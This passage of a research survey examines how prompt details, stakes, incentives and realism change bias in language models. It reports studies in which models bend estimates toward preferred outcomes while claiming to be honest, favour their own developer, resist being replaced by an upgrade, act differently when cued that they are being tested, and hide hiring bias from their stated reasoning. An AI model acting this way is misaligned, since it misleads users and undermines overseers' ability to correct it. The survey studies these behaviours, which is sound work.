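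Something other than formality may have raised the price, because the photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose. GPT-5.6 gave its highest estimate for the party photograph, more than twice its estimate for the formal photograph. Grok's estimates depended more on whether anyone was wearing the necklace than on the clothes. The written descriptions don't differ in lighting, but the earrings in them change from drops to hoops.

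Using the clothes as evidence may also be sensible, because a model can't tell from a photograph what a gold-coloured chain cost, and people in expensive clothes may well own more expensive jewellery. But the effect persisted when Lee told the models to disregard the clothing and setting, which is a clearer sign of bias. Claude Fable 5's formal-to-yard ratio fell only to 2.58, and the other models showed no reliable reduction. When Claude Fable 5 saw both photographs in one conversation, its ratio was 1.48, perhaps because its first estimate anchored the second.

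Lee also kept the photograph the same and changed only its stated source, from a personal social media account to a company website. This change isolates the formality of the setting better. It made no significant difference in any model, although the samples were too small to detect a modest effect.

The necklace study measures a bias caused by the setting. It does not test whether a formal setting changes some other bias, such as a racial one. To test that, a researcher could photograph wearers of different races in both settings and compare the racial gap in necklace prices between the settings.

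### What the wording suggests about the writer

A writer's phrasing may affect the help they receive, even when the task stays the same. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. The first version used features that earlier research had found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The second was more direct. Across four older models, the first version generally got simpler replies, most consistently for emails. It also got less formal replies, whereas asking the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name had virtually no effect.

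These are differences in style, and a plainer email is not necessarily worse. The effect would disadvantage women only if they do write to chatbots this way and get worse results from simpler documents. Some rewrites also changed the request. "Let's compose an email together" is a request to collaborate, and in the researchers' example the model offers help before it gives a draft.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not simply copying the prompt's style, because the prompt's formality explained little of the variation in the replies' formality. But most of that variation could come from differences between tasks, so copying could still account for much of the smaller gap between replies to two versions of the same request.

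Other studies have looked at effects on advice and accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or the style of the text changed, although some rewrites may have hidden clinical details. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used real conversations to convey who the user was, but some users may have stated their identity outright, so its results do not isolate the effect of wording. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026), a leading model answered fewer factual questions correctly in African American English and Indian English than in standard English. This result does not show whether any other bias changed.

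*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that wording alone can trigger a social bias. The researchers translated 350 Wikipedia passages from seven dialects, such as Bavarian, into standard German. They then showed ten models both versions of a passage, presented as the work of two writers, and had the models make decisions about the writers, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every decision fits the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so more than 95% of those decisions fitted the stereotype that dialect speakers are less educated.

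The two passages had the same content, so the model could tell the writers apart almost only by their dialect. Asking it to match two writers to two jobs makes that difference unusually prominent, and the bias might be smaller if the model assessed each writer alone.

A model might also treat dialect as bad spelling. To check this, Bui and colleagues added random errors to the standard German text, altering each word with 50% probability, and asked the models to match adjectives to the writers. For five of the six traits tested, all but friendliness, every model showed more bias against dialect than against the garbled text, though not every difference was significant.

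Replacing the passages with a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect", usually made the bias stronger. In the decision task, the label and the passages differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those. The sign-off names, by contrast, had almost no effect. They only hinted at the user's gender in a writing task, whereas the label specified exactly how the two people being judged differed.

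## Do higher stakes make a bias smaller or larger?

Higher stakes often change a model's answers, but they have not consistently made biases smaller or larger. In the closest thing to a direct test, making a decision more serious increased a bias in three models and reduced it in three others. Some of the largest effects came from prompts that gave the model a reason to prefer one answer, even a reason as trivial as sparing the user an embarrassing run.

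"Stakes" can mean the seriousness of the situation, the consequences of an answer for other people, or its consequences for the model. Suppose a user asks a model to estimate an accountant's salary. The user might add that a court will rely on the estimate, promise a donation to charity if it is above $60,000, warn that the company will replace the model if it is poor, or offer the model a $100 tip for a perfect answer. The court case is a reason to be careful but doesn't favour a high or a low figure, whereas the donation favours a high one. If the donation pushes estimates up, the model is favouring one outcome over the other, so we can't use this result to measure how importance alone affects its judgement.

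### More serious situations

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, gave twelve models professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one experiment, the dilemmas had low-stakes and high-stakes versions, and the professional rule required the same action in both. For example, a doctor's duty to be open with a patient applies whether the missing information has serious or minor consequences. A panel of three of the twelve models judged whether each response followed the rule.

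The average score for appropriate behaviour was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Most of this difference came from a minority of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. In 43 of them, the high-stakes and low-stakes scores differed by more than 20 points, and the high-stakes score was higher in 38 of those 43. Naming the profession outright, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, changed the average by only about one point.

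In medicine, higher stakes raised some scores and lowered others. On honesty with patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes. On patient confidentiality, ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. Models seem to disclose more when a situation looks serious, which could explain both results. Disclosing more satisfies a rule that requires honesty but breaks one that requires confidentiality.

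Another large gap depends on the judge. On confidentiality owed to national-security institutions, the panel of three judges gave models 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, but one of those judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave them about 75% in both. The overall gap of roughly ten points appears with every judge.

This experiment measures appropriateness rather than how stakes change another bias. The stakes were themselves the irrelevant detail, because they did not alter the rule, and they clearly caused errors. No pair of prompts differed in a detail such as the patient's race, so we can't tell whether models treated patients more equally when more was at stake. Floor and ceiling effects would also make that hard to measure with scores as extreme as Llama's.

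In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a bias in serious situations, using 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal rights. They wrote versions of each scenario with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and worded each chance as a gain ("80% chance of success"), as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding") and neutrally. Seven models answered the resulting 2,880 prompts with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

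Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.6% of cases, and the most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. In a follow-up test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so the wording of the odds was probably the main cause.

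All 240 scenarios are high-stakes, however, so the 32.4% shows how large the bias is but not whether the stakes change it. The same models might change their answers just as often on a low-stakes decision, such as whether to buy a raffle ticket. The wording had a larger effect when the odds were worse, moving the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. But this comparison varies how likely the bad outcome is rather than how serious it is, so it doesn't test the effect of stakes either.

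Higher stakes seem to make models sound more careful. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identified a direction in a model's activations associated with high-stakes questions, then pushed the activations in that direction while the model answered a question about buying a laptop. The model advised the user to consider their long-term financial goals. But a model can sound more careful and still be just as biased, because it can give two people equally cautious advice that points in different directions.

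### Larger sums of money

Researchers can raise the stakes of a choice about money without changing anything else about it. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. The gamble was equally likely to pay half its average value or one and a half times that value, so a $10 gamble paid $5 or $15. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where the model switched from one option to the other, and repeated this for gambles worth between $10 and $10 million.

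A model that treats a sure $9.50 as equal to the $10 gamble gives up 5% of the average value to avoid risk. The table shows this percentage at the two ends of the range.

| Approximate share of the average value given up to avoid risk | $10 gamble | $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

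Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, the two smaller models in the test, stayed within 4% of zero at every amount.

The four larger models therefore became more cautious as the sums grew, as people tend to do in experiments with real payoffs, but this isn't necessarily a growing bias. Suppose a person has $100,000 and gets satisfaction in proportion to the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption in economics. To them, a gamble between $5 and $15 is worth almost exactly $10, while a gamble between $5 million and $15 million is worth about $8.7 million, or 13% less than its average value. Someone who follows expected utility theory perfectly would therefore show much the same increase in caution as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On this reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour at low stakes is harder to defend, because it gave up 10% to avoid the risk of losing a few dollars.

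Another result from the same study is closer to a measure of bias. Mikaelson and colleagues put risky choices into realistic settings, then changed the prompts in small ways and recorded how far the switching point moved. It moved by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale in the three settings where a bad outcome had a stated serious consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. It moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in three others, where a bad outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue or trips.

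Stating a serious consequence may therefore make a model less sensitive to wording. The researchers think this happened because the consequence left only one defensible rule, which was to avoid the disaster. If so, the clarity of the consequence mattered more than its seriousness. Some of the prompt changes were also relevant to the task. In some settings, most of the change in the model's answers came from an added sentence that told it to maximise the quantity in question, and a model should respond to that instruction.

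### When something depends on the answer

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that consequences can bias a model. It asks for estimates of nine quantities that are almost impossible to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In the main experiment, the user adds that, because of a bet with a friend, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swaps the two causes. In both versions, the user asks for the most accurate estimate possible, and the donation has no bearing on the correct answer.

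The threshold is the median of the model's own answers when the prompt doesn't mention a bet. A model that ignores the bet should therefore land on the good side about half the time. If *p* is the share of answers on the good side, averaged over the two versions, then:

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

The score is 0 if the bet has no effect and 1 if every answer leads to the good donation. Averaging the two versions also cancels out anchoring, because drifting towards the threshold, or always guessing high, raises a model's score in one version and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

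The score varied widely between leading models. It was 0.16 for GPT-5.6, meaning 58% of its answers fell on the good side. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about 0.8, or 90% of answers. Betley and colleagues caution against using these scores to rank models. They developed the tests mainly on Claude models, and a low score could mean either that a model doesn't let the donation affect its answers or that it has little preference between the causes.

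The models' written reasoning suggests how the bias arises. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 could secure the good donation by answering below 40 million. It first calculated 54 million spots, then revised this to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while stating that it was giving its honest estimate. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side in 92% of cases when it started there, and in 48% when it started on the bad side. A model can produce a strong bias without any obviously dishonest step if it questions estimates on the bad side and accepts those on the good side.

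To see which consequences mattered, the researchers varied what depended on the estimate and ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

| What depended on the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| A donation to a good cause or to UNICEF, with no alternative mentioned | Both Claude models and Gemini favoured the donation |
| A donation to a good cause, or another round of beers | Only Gemini favoured the donation |
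| Whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked | All four models favoured avoiding the run, and the bias was at or near its highest |
| Whether the user or the friend picked the charity | The Claude models favoured the user, Gemini did so slightly and GPT-5.5 did not |
| Which of two well-known charities received the money (five pairs) | The Claude models showed a preference in two pairs and the others in none |

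The importance of the consequence did not determine the size of the bias. The naked run, a brief embarrassment, had as much influence as any donation, perhaps because the models regarded it as unsafe. In one of the charity pairs, both organisations fight malaria, so the money might save lives whichever one receives it, but this pair produced no bias, presumably because the models had no favourite. The result with the beers is harder to explain, because a donation to a good cause depended on the estimate there too, yet the Claude models were no longer biased towards it.

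These variants show that bias depends on whether a model prefers one outcome, but they don't show how stakes alone affect bias, because no version changed the size of the donation. Comparing a $10 donation with a $10 million donation to the same cause would show whether bias grows with the stakes.

A preference can also bias an answer when nothing depends on the answer. In another test, the user quoted a tweet criticising language models and asked how likely such models were to lead to artificial general intelligence at any company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, their developer, than when it tagged a competitor. They showed a similar bias when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic and asked whether the AI bubble would burst.

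The same donation can have very different effects depending on the rest of the prompt. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of a model evaluation reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.7 almost to zero. The system prompt that Anthropic uses for its chatbot more than halved the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges evaluating other models generally became more lenient when told that their verdicts had consequences.

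### When the model's own future is at stake

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge a software upgrade differently when they are the software that would be replaced. They use "self-preservation" only to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying that the model is aware of anything.

Each of the 1,000 scenarios compares the test scores of a system in use with those of a possible replacement, which scores up to five percentage points higher on average. The model decides whether to upgrade twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. Making the same choice both times is consistent. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model keeps the old system when playing that system but upgrades when playing the replacement.

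Across 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, and exceeded 40% in 13 of them. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also choose against itself in both roles 25% of the time. This was extremely rare, so random answers cannot explain the results. The bias was strongest when the two systems had similar scores. When playing the existing system, models often raised costs or risks that the prompt did not mention, then dismissed them when playing the replacement.

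A model with a low rate can still judge poorly. In a separate test with real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including GPT-5, which scored lower on a difficult science exam.

Some of the bias may come from the role itself. A model told that it is the existing system may argue for that system because the role seems to require it, much as the short-seller persona produced gloomier readings of company reports. One variation gave the model less to lose by describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system. In Qwen3-30B, this lowered the self-preservation rate from 77% to 68% in the standard version and from 33% to 17% in the reasoning version, so the bias seems to shrink when the threat is smaller. However, the reasoning version's rate varied considerably between runs, and replacing a system with a close relative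 also sounds less disruptive, which is a legitimate reason to upgrade.

Migliarini and colleagues also raised the stakes of the decision while the model still faced replacement. In this version, the existing system was a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement, but the two were otherwise equally capable.

| Self-preservation rate | Ordinary upgrade | Security risk | Change, in percentage points |
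|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 69.6% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 76.6% | 78.4% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 33.1% | 46.0% | +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 30.8% | −10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.7% | 36.8% | −17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% | 47.6% | −16.6 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how seriousness affects an existing bias. The bias persisted in all six models, as the researchers stress, but it grew in three and shrank in others. Two of the increases were small, and the third was in the model whose rate varied most between runs. The decreases were larger, so the results slightly favour a smaller bias when the risk is serious. Even that may have little to do with stakes, because a security flaw is a stronger argument for upgrading than a slightly lower test score, and models were already less biased when the case for upgrading was clear.

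Models can be more cautious when they gamble for a human than when they gamble for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated their gambles with tokens instead of dollars and told the model that it was playing for itself, for another AI or for a human. Five of the nine models behaved differently depending on whom they played for, and all five were at least as cautious for the human as for themselves or another AI. Claude Opus 5 valued a gamble worth ten tokens on average at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and at 8.0 when it played for a human.

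In a second round, the tokens determined how much computing power an AI would receive, how strongly its future behaviour would be steered towards being helpful, or how much money a person would get. This produced 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 of them towards greater caution. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of these stakes. As with the larger sums of money, the extra caution is a change in preference and not clearly an error. When playing for a person, the models were told to estimate what that person would want, and many people dislike risk.

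### Tips, bonuses and threats

A social media post suggested that models give better responses if the user offers a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this with sentences such as "I'm going to tip $1000 for a perfect response!" and with a version in which the user refuses to tip.

More recent tests give little reason to expect higher stakes to improve accuracy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums, sudoku puzzles and counting zeros in a table. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. The models already got every sum right without an incentive, but they had room to improve on the sudoku puzzles, of which they solved only a quarter. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money slightly lowered the performance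 of one small model, Mistral 7B, from 5.11 to 5.01 on the study's scale.

Incentives can still affect how a model answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B maths problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of its answers when the prompt praised caution and in 4% when it praised confidence. With medium reasoning, accuracy was the same under both prompts. With high reasoning, the model got 19 of 24 answers right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

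None of those experiments measured bias, but *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) did. It studied models that label texts for researchers, for example by recording a person's occupation. If the text doesn't reveal the occupation, the correct label is "cannot determine". Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people, with no information about occupation, age or country, and gave each person either the name of one of 995 public figures or a matched invented name. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of three models tested, supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often with the famous name than with the invented one.

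Incentives made these errors more common. When the instructions warned that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, the rate rose by 8.7 percentage points. A bonus for every specific label raised it by 12.4 points.

The bonus rewards the error because it pays for anything other than "cannot determine". The threat may also encourage the error, though less obviously, because almost all the unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity and so could pass as accurate answers. Like the charity donation, both incentives make one answer more attractive, so neither isolates the effect of stakes. A fairer test would offer a bonus for every correct label, counting "cannot determine" as correct where it applies. It would also help to know whether the errors rose more for famous names than for unknown ones, since a bonus for specific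 labels could encourage guessing about everyone.

### Why caution does not settle the direction

In these experiments, models generally become more cautious when more is at stake, although some do not change and, in medicine, greater concern for the patient may lead a model to reveal a secret. A more cautious model is not necessarily less biased, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model rates a treatment 70 out of 100 when the prompt describes the odds as a gain and 60 when it describes the same odds as a loss. The model recommends the treatment if the rating meets a threshold, which rises with the stakes. At a threshold of 50, it recommends the treatment under both wordings, so no bias is visible. At 65, it recommends the treatment only under the gain wording. At 80, it recommends the treatment under neither, and the bias seems to have disappeared. The wording shifts the rating by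 ten points throughout, so the change in threshold alone makes the bias appear in the recommendations and then disappear. A stricter threshold for hiring can have the same effect on a gap between applicants.

The evidence therefore does not show that higher stakes generally make a bias smaller or larger. When the stakes favour a particular answer, models often move towards it, but how far they move depends on their preferences and the rest of the prompt. When the stakes only make a decision more serious, the few available comparisons give conflicting results. Telling a model that a decision matters does not reliably make it fairer, and discrimination in Claude 2.0 increased when Tamkin and colleagues added emotional phrases to that effect.

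## What happens to bias when a bare test is made to look like real use?

A company that screens job applicants with a language model usually writes a much more detailed prompt than those used in bias tests. The company's prompt may give the model a role, describe the employer, set a rule for selection and ask for reasons. When researchers added such details to a hiring test, a racial gap grew from about one percentage point to between six and nine. In the largest test of cognitive biases, however, more detailed prompts usually reduced the biases.

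### Adding an employer to a hiring test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a hiring test that models seemed to pass. They took more than 100 real CVs from IT workers and gave each one names typical of Black and White men and women, without changing the qualifications. They told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. In one, they told the model only that discrimination is illegal, and in another they told it neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to treat them worse.

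With this bare prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and a long description of its culture from its careers page, and in some cases the job's location. In some versions, they also asked the model for one or two sentences of reasoning before its decision, or told it to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

The table shows the results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions. In the Claude column, Claude 4 Sonnet made the yes-or-no decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made those with reasoning.

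| Gap in favour of Black applicants, in percentage points (average acceptance rate in brackets) | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, yes or no | 1.1 (84%) | 0.5 (80%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Meta's details, yes or no | 8.9 (68%) | 8.4 (49%) | 6.6 (59%) |
| Meta's details, reasoning first | 2.4 (84%) | 0.1 (87%) | 3.9 (80%) |
| Meta's details, reasoning first, top 10% only | 7.8 (62%) | 7.4 (47%) | 4.6 (20%) |

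Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias and that the strict rule brought it back. Gemini's results clearly fit this pattern, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.9 points with reasoning, and the strict rule added less than one point. In the Claude column, the change of model may explain part of the drop.

Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The largest average racial gap was in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, where Meta's details increased the gap from 2.0 to 11.6 points. The gap reached 14.9 points with one of the four instructions. Gender gaps were usually smaller, although Gemini's reached 14.0 points with one instruction under the strict rule.

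The gaps were about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the part of Meta's careers page that mentions people from varied backgrounds, so that text does not seem to explain the direction of the bias. They also found a bias in the same direction for a job at Palantir in Texas. When the prompt included Meta's details and the warning against favouring disadvantaged groups, Black applicants still had an advantage of 7.1 points in Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o and 10.8 in Gemini.

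The bias did not show in the models' reasoning. In one test where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points, its decision on 63 CVs changed with the applicant's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one of these CVs under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that skills from a military career would transfer to Meta. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, and one reason it gave was that his experience was mostly in the military and government.

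Because instructions failed to prevent these gaps, Karvonen and Marks recommend editing the model's internal signals for race and gender instead.

### More biased, or only stricter?

The gaps were larger when the models accepted fewer people. Gemini accepted 80% of applicants with the bare prompt and 49% with Meta's details. Asking for reasoning raised its acceptance rate to 87%, and the gap disappeared. The strict rule lowered the rate to 47%, and the gap returned. The bare test may have hidden an existing bias, because a low threshold can stop a difference in ratings from changing decisions.

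A ceiling effect on the percentages does not explain the whole increase. On the log-odds scale, the gap calculated from the average rates still rises from about 0.08 to 0.41 in Claude 4 Sonnet and from 0.03 to 0.34 in Gemini. But log odds do not fully solve the problem, because the log-odds gap also depends on how many CVs are close to the model's threshold. A stricter model may have more borderline cases, where a small advantage can change the decision.

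Strictness alone does not predict the size of the gap either. Gemma 3 12B accepted 53% of applicants when the prompt included Meta's details, and 59% when it included General Motors' details and the strict rule. These rates are similar, but the racial gap was 10.3 points for Meta and 5.3 for General Motors, so the content of the prompt seems to matter as well.

The published results do not include a test of the strict rule with the bare prompt, so they can't show how much of the gap strictness could produce without a company description. They also lack a control with a long passage of irrelevant text, so some of the effect could come from the prompt's length. Because every prompt contained an instruction against bias, the experiment can't show whether those instructions reduced the gaps or helped to push them in favour of Black applicants.

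### Newer models and a Japanese company

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a later audit, found smaller racial gaps. Fourteen models acted as hiring managers for about 6,000 real job postings, and each prompt named the employer, job title and location. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The thirteen newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

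Naming an employer is therefore not enough to produce a large gap in these models. But the prompts didn't describe the company's culture or set a strict selection rule, so the results do not show whether newer models would pass the test that Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o failed. Most of the newer models favoured Black applicants even though the prompts included no instruction against bias, so such an instruction is not necessary for a bias in that direction.

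Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked models to score applicants from 1 to 10 instead of accepting or rejecting them. Scores can reveal small differences in how a model rates two people it would interview. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, assessed 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, using prompts written in Japanese. The jobs were finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. Each CV appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names with the same surname.

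Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, as if about one in six had been given an extra point. The advantage appeared in all four jobs. It was smallest in Llama 3.3 70B, where it was not statistically significant.

The researchers then told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell only to 0.14 points, and the change was not significant. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.07 points, which would still leave more than half the gap. The study shows that the bias can persist in a realistic setting despite such an instruction, though the researchers tested only one wording. Every version of the prompt described a Japanese company, so the study can't show whether the realistic setting increased the bias.

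Removing the names eliminated the gap because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name, and other details can still suggest an applicant's race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names but added membership of a college alumni group, Mistral Small 24B favoured applicants from historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges may also have differed in prestige, but editing the model's signals for race greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

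### Cues that the prompt is a test of gender bias

Bare prompts might also produce less bias because they resemble bias tests. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied this by adding two cues to simple prompts about people's appearance, such as "There is a person with long hair", and measuring how likely the model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". One cue was an instruction, such as "Complete the following description". The other was a mention of gender, such as asking the model to infer the person's gender while completing the description. They added the cues separately where the task allowed it.

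They measured how far each cue moved probability from one pronoun to another:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

In an invented example, the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are 60%, 30% and 10% without a cue and 30%, 30% and 40% with one. The shift is half the sum of the sizes of the changes, (30 + 0 + 30) / 2, or 30 percentage points. A shift of 0 means the cue had no effect, and the maximum is 100 points.

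Across six open models, the shift was mostly around 50 points. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B. The cues consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the results for "she" varied. The models made fewer assumptions about gender when the prompt looked more like a gender-bias test.

Part of this shift may come from other changes to the prompts. In the sample multiple-choice prompts, the version that mentions pronouns offers "They" where the other version offers "She". If the researchers used these options throughout, this difference alone could have made "they" more common in that task.

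In a second experiment, Gao and Kreiss made a smaller change. They added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of an existing test that asks whether men or women prefer a subject or activity. In the largest Flan-T5 model, the bias score fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions. In another Flan-T5 model, it went from 0.42 to −0.10, so the bias slightly reversed.

These lower scores do not necessarily mean that the models judged the questions more fairly. The largest model's answers also became much less varied, with a measure of their diversity falling from 0.96 to 0.35. If it was giving the same answer to most questions, its answers could not differ much between subjects stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female, similar to a floor effect.

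### Does a model have to recognise the test?

Models appear less biased in bare tests, possibly because they recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result. If so, they would show more bias when a prompt looks like real use.

Gao and Kreiss argue that a model need not recognize that it is being tested to produce their results. Common bias tests differ from most other text in a model's training data, and a model may learn to give neutral answers to their typical wording. It could then be responding only to the word "gender" or the format of a test question. They compare this to image models that identify birds partly by whether the background is land or water. Such a model can use a pattern that happened to be useful in training without understanding why the pattern was there.

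This explanation fits the Flan-T5 results well. Even the smallest version became less biased when the prompt began with "Gender Bias Test:", and such a small, old model seems more likely to have learned a response to those words than to have reasoned about being tested. But the argument shows only that these experiments can be explained without evaluation awareness, and Gao and Kreiss accept that their results are compatible with it.

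In the donation experiment by Betley and colleagues, a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation reduced bias. Evaluation awareness could explain this result, since the note tells the model that it is being evaluated. However, the model could also be responding to the wording, because it may have learned to answer more carefully after the word "evaluation", just as it might after "Gender Bias Test:". The result also does not show that models recognise ordinary bias tests without being told. Claude Opus 4.8 treated the donation question as a test in only about 5% of its full reasoning texts.

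A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six open models and found that all six distinguished evaluation from ordinary use in at least some layers. However, a model can represent this distinction without using it to choose an answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured whether models' reasoning revealed the influence of a stated preference, not social or cognitive bias. It also checked whether a difference between two contexts arose because models recognized that they were being evaluated. In 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of reasoning texts in any condition treated the task as an evaluation, and the difference remained when those texts were excluded. Stated awareness of evaluation was therefore not the main cause of the difference,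 but the check would have missed any awareness that the models did not write down.

Evaluation awareness also does not easily explain the hiring results. It would predict a larger bias with Meta's details, as Karvonen and Marks found. But asking Gemini for a short explanation removed almost the whole gap while those details were still in the prompt. For awareness to account for this, the request for reasons would have had to make a realistic prompt look like a test again, and the strict rule would then have had to undo that. The changes in acceptance rates are a simpler explanation, although Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognised the test.

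A better experiment would make it clear to the model that a prompt is a test without using phrases such as "bias test". For example, the model could receive several CVs that are identical except for the names. If its bias then fell and its activations also moved towards those typical of evaluations, the case for awareness would be stronger. If its bias fell only when the prompt included such phrases, that would favour the learned-response explanation.

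### When more detail reduces bias

Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts often reduced bias. They tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases, using 220 scenario templates and five levels of detail. The first level contained little more than the question. The second added context and a clear statement of the task. The third listed steps to follow, and the fourth described a good answer, with words such as "objective" and "accurate". The fifth added true information about the subject, as a system that looks up documents might.

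The table shows the average share of answers that were biased.

| Bias | Bare question | Context | Steps | Standards | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 38.9% | 35.1% | 37.5% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| Availability (judging risk by vivid examples) | 27.8% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 13.4% |
| Confirmation (favouring an existing belief) | 13.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Framing | 52.7% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
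| Interpretation (reading an ambiguous event as good or bad) | 44.5% | 38.9% | 39.5% | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Prospect theory (giving losses too much weight) | 45.8% | 41.0% | 40.1% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Representativeness (judging by a stereotype) | 55.8% | 60.4% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Overattribution (blaming character instead of circumstances) | 33.3% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 45.3% | 46.1% |

The largest improvement was in availability bias, which fell by 14.9 percentage points. Overattribution was the only bias that was worse than with the bare question at every higher level of detail. Knipper and colleagues report an increase of up to 8.8%, but their averages show a rise of 14.4 points from the bare question to the version with steps.

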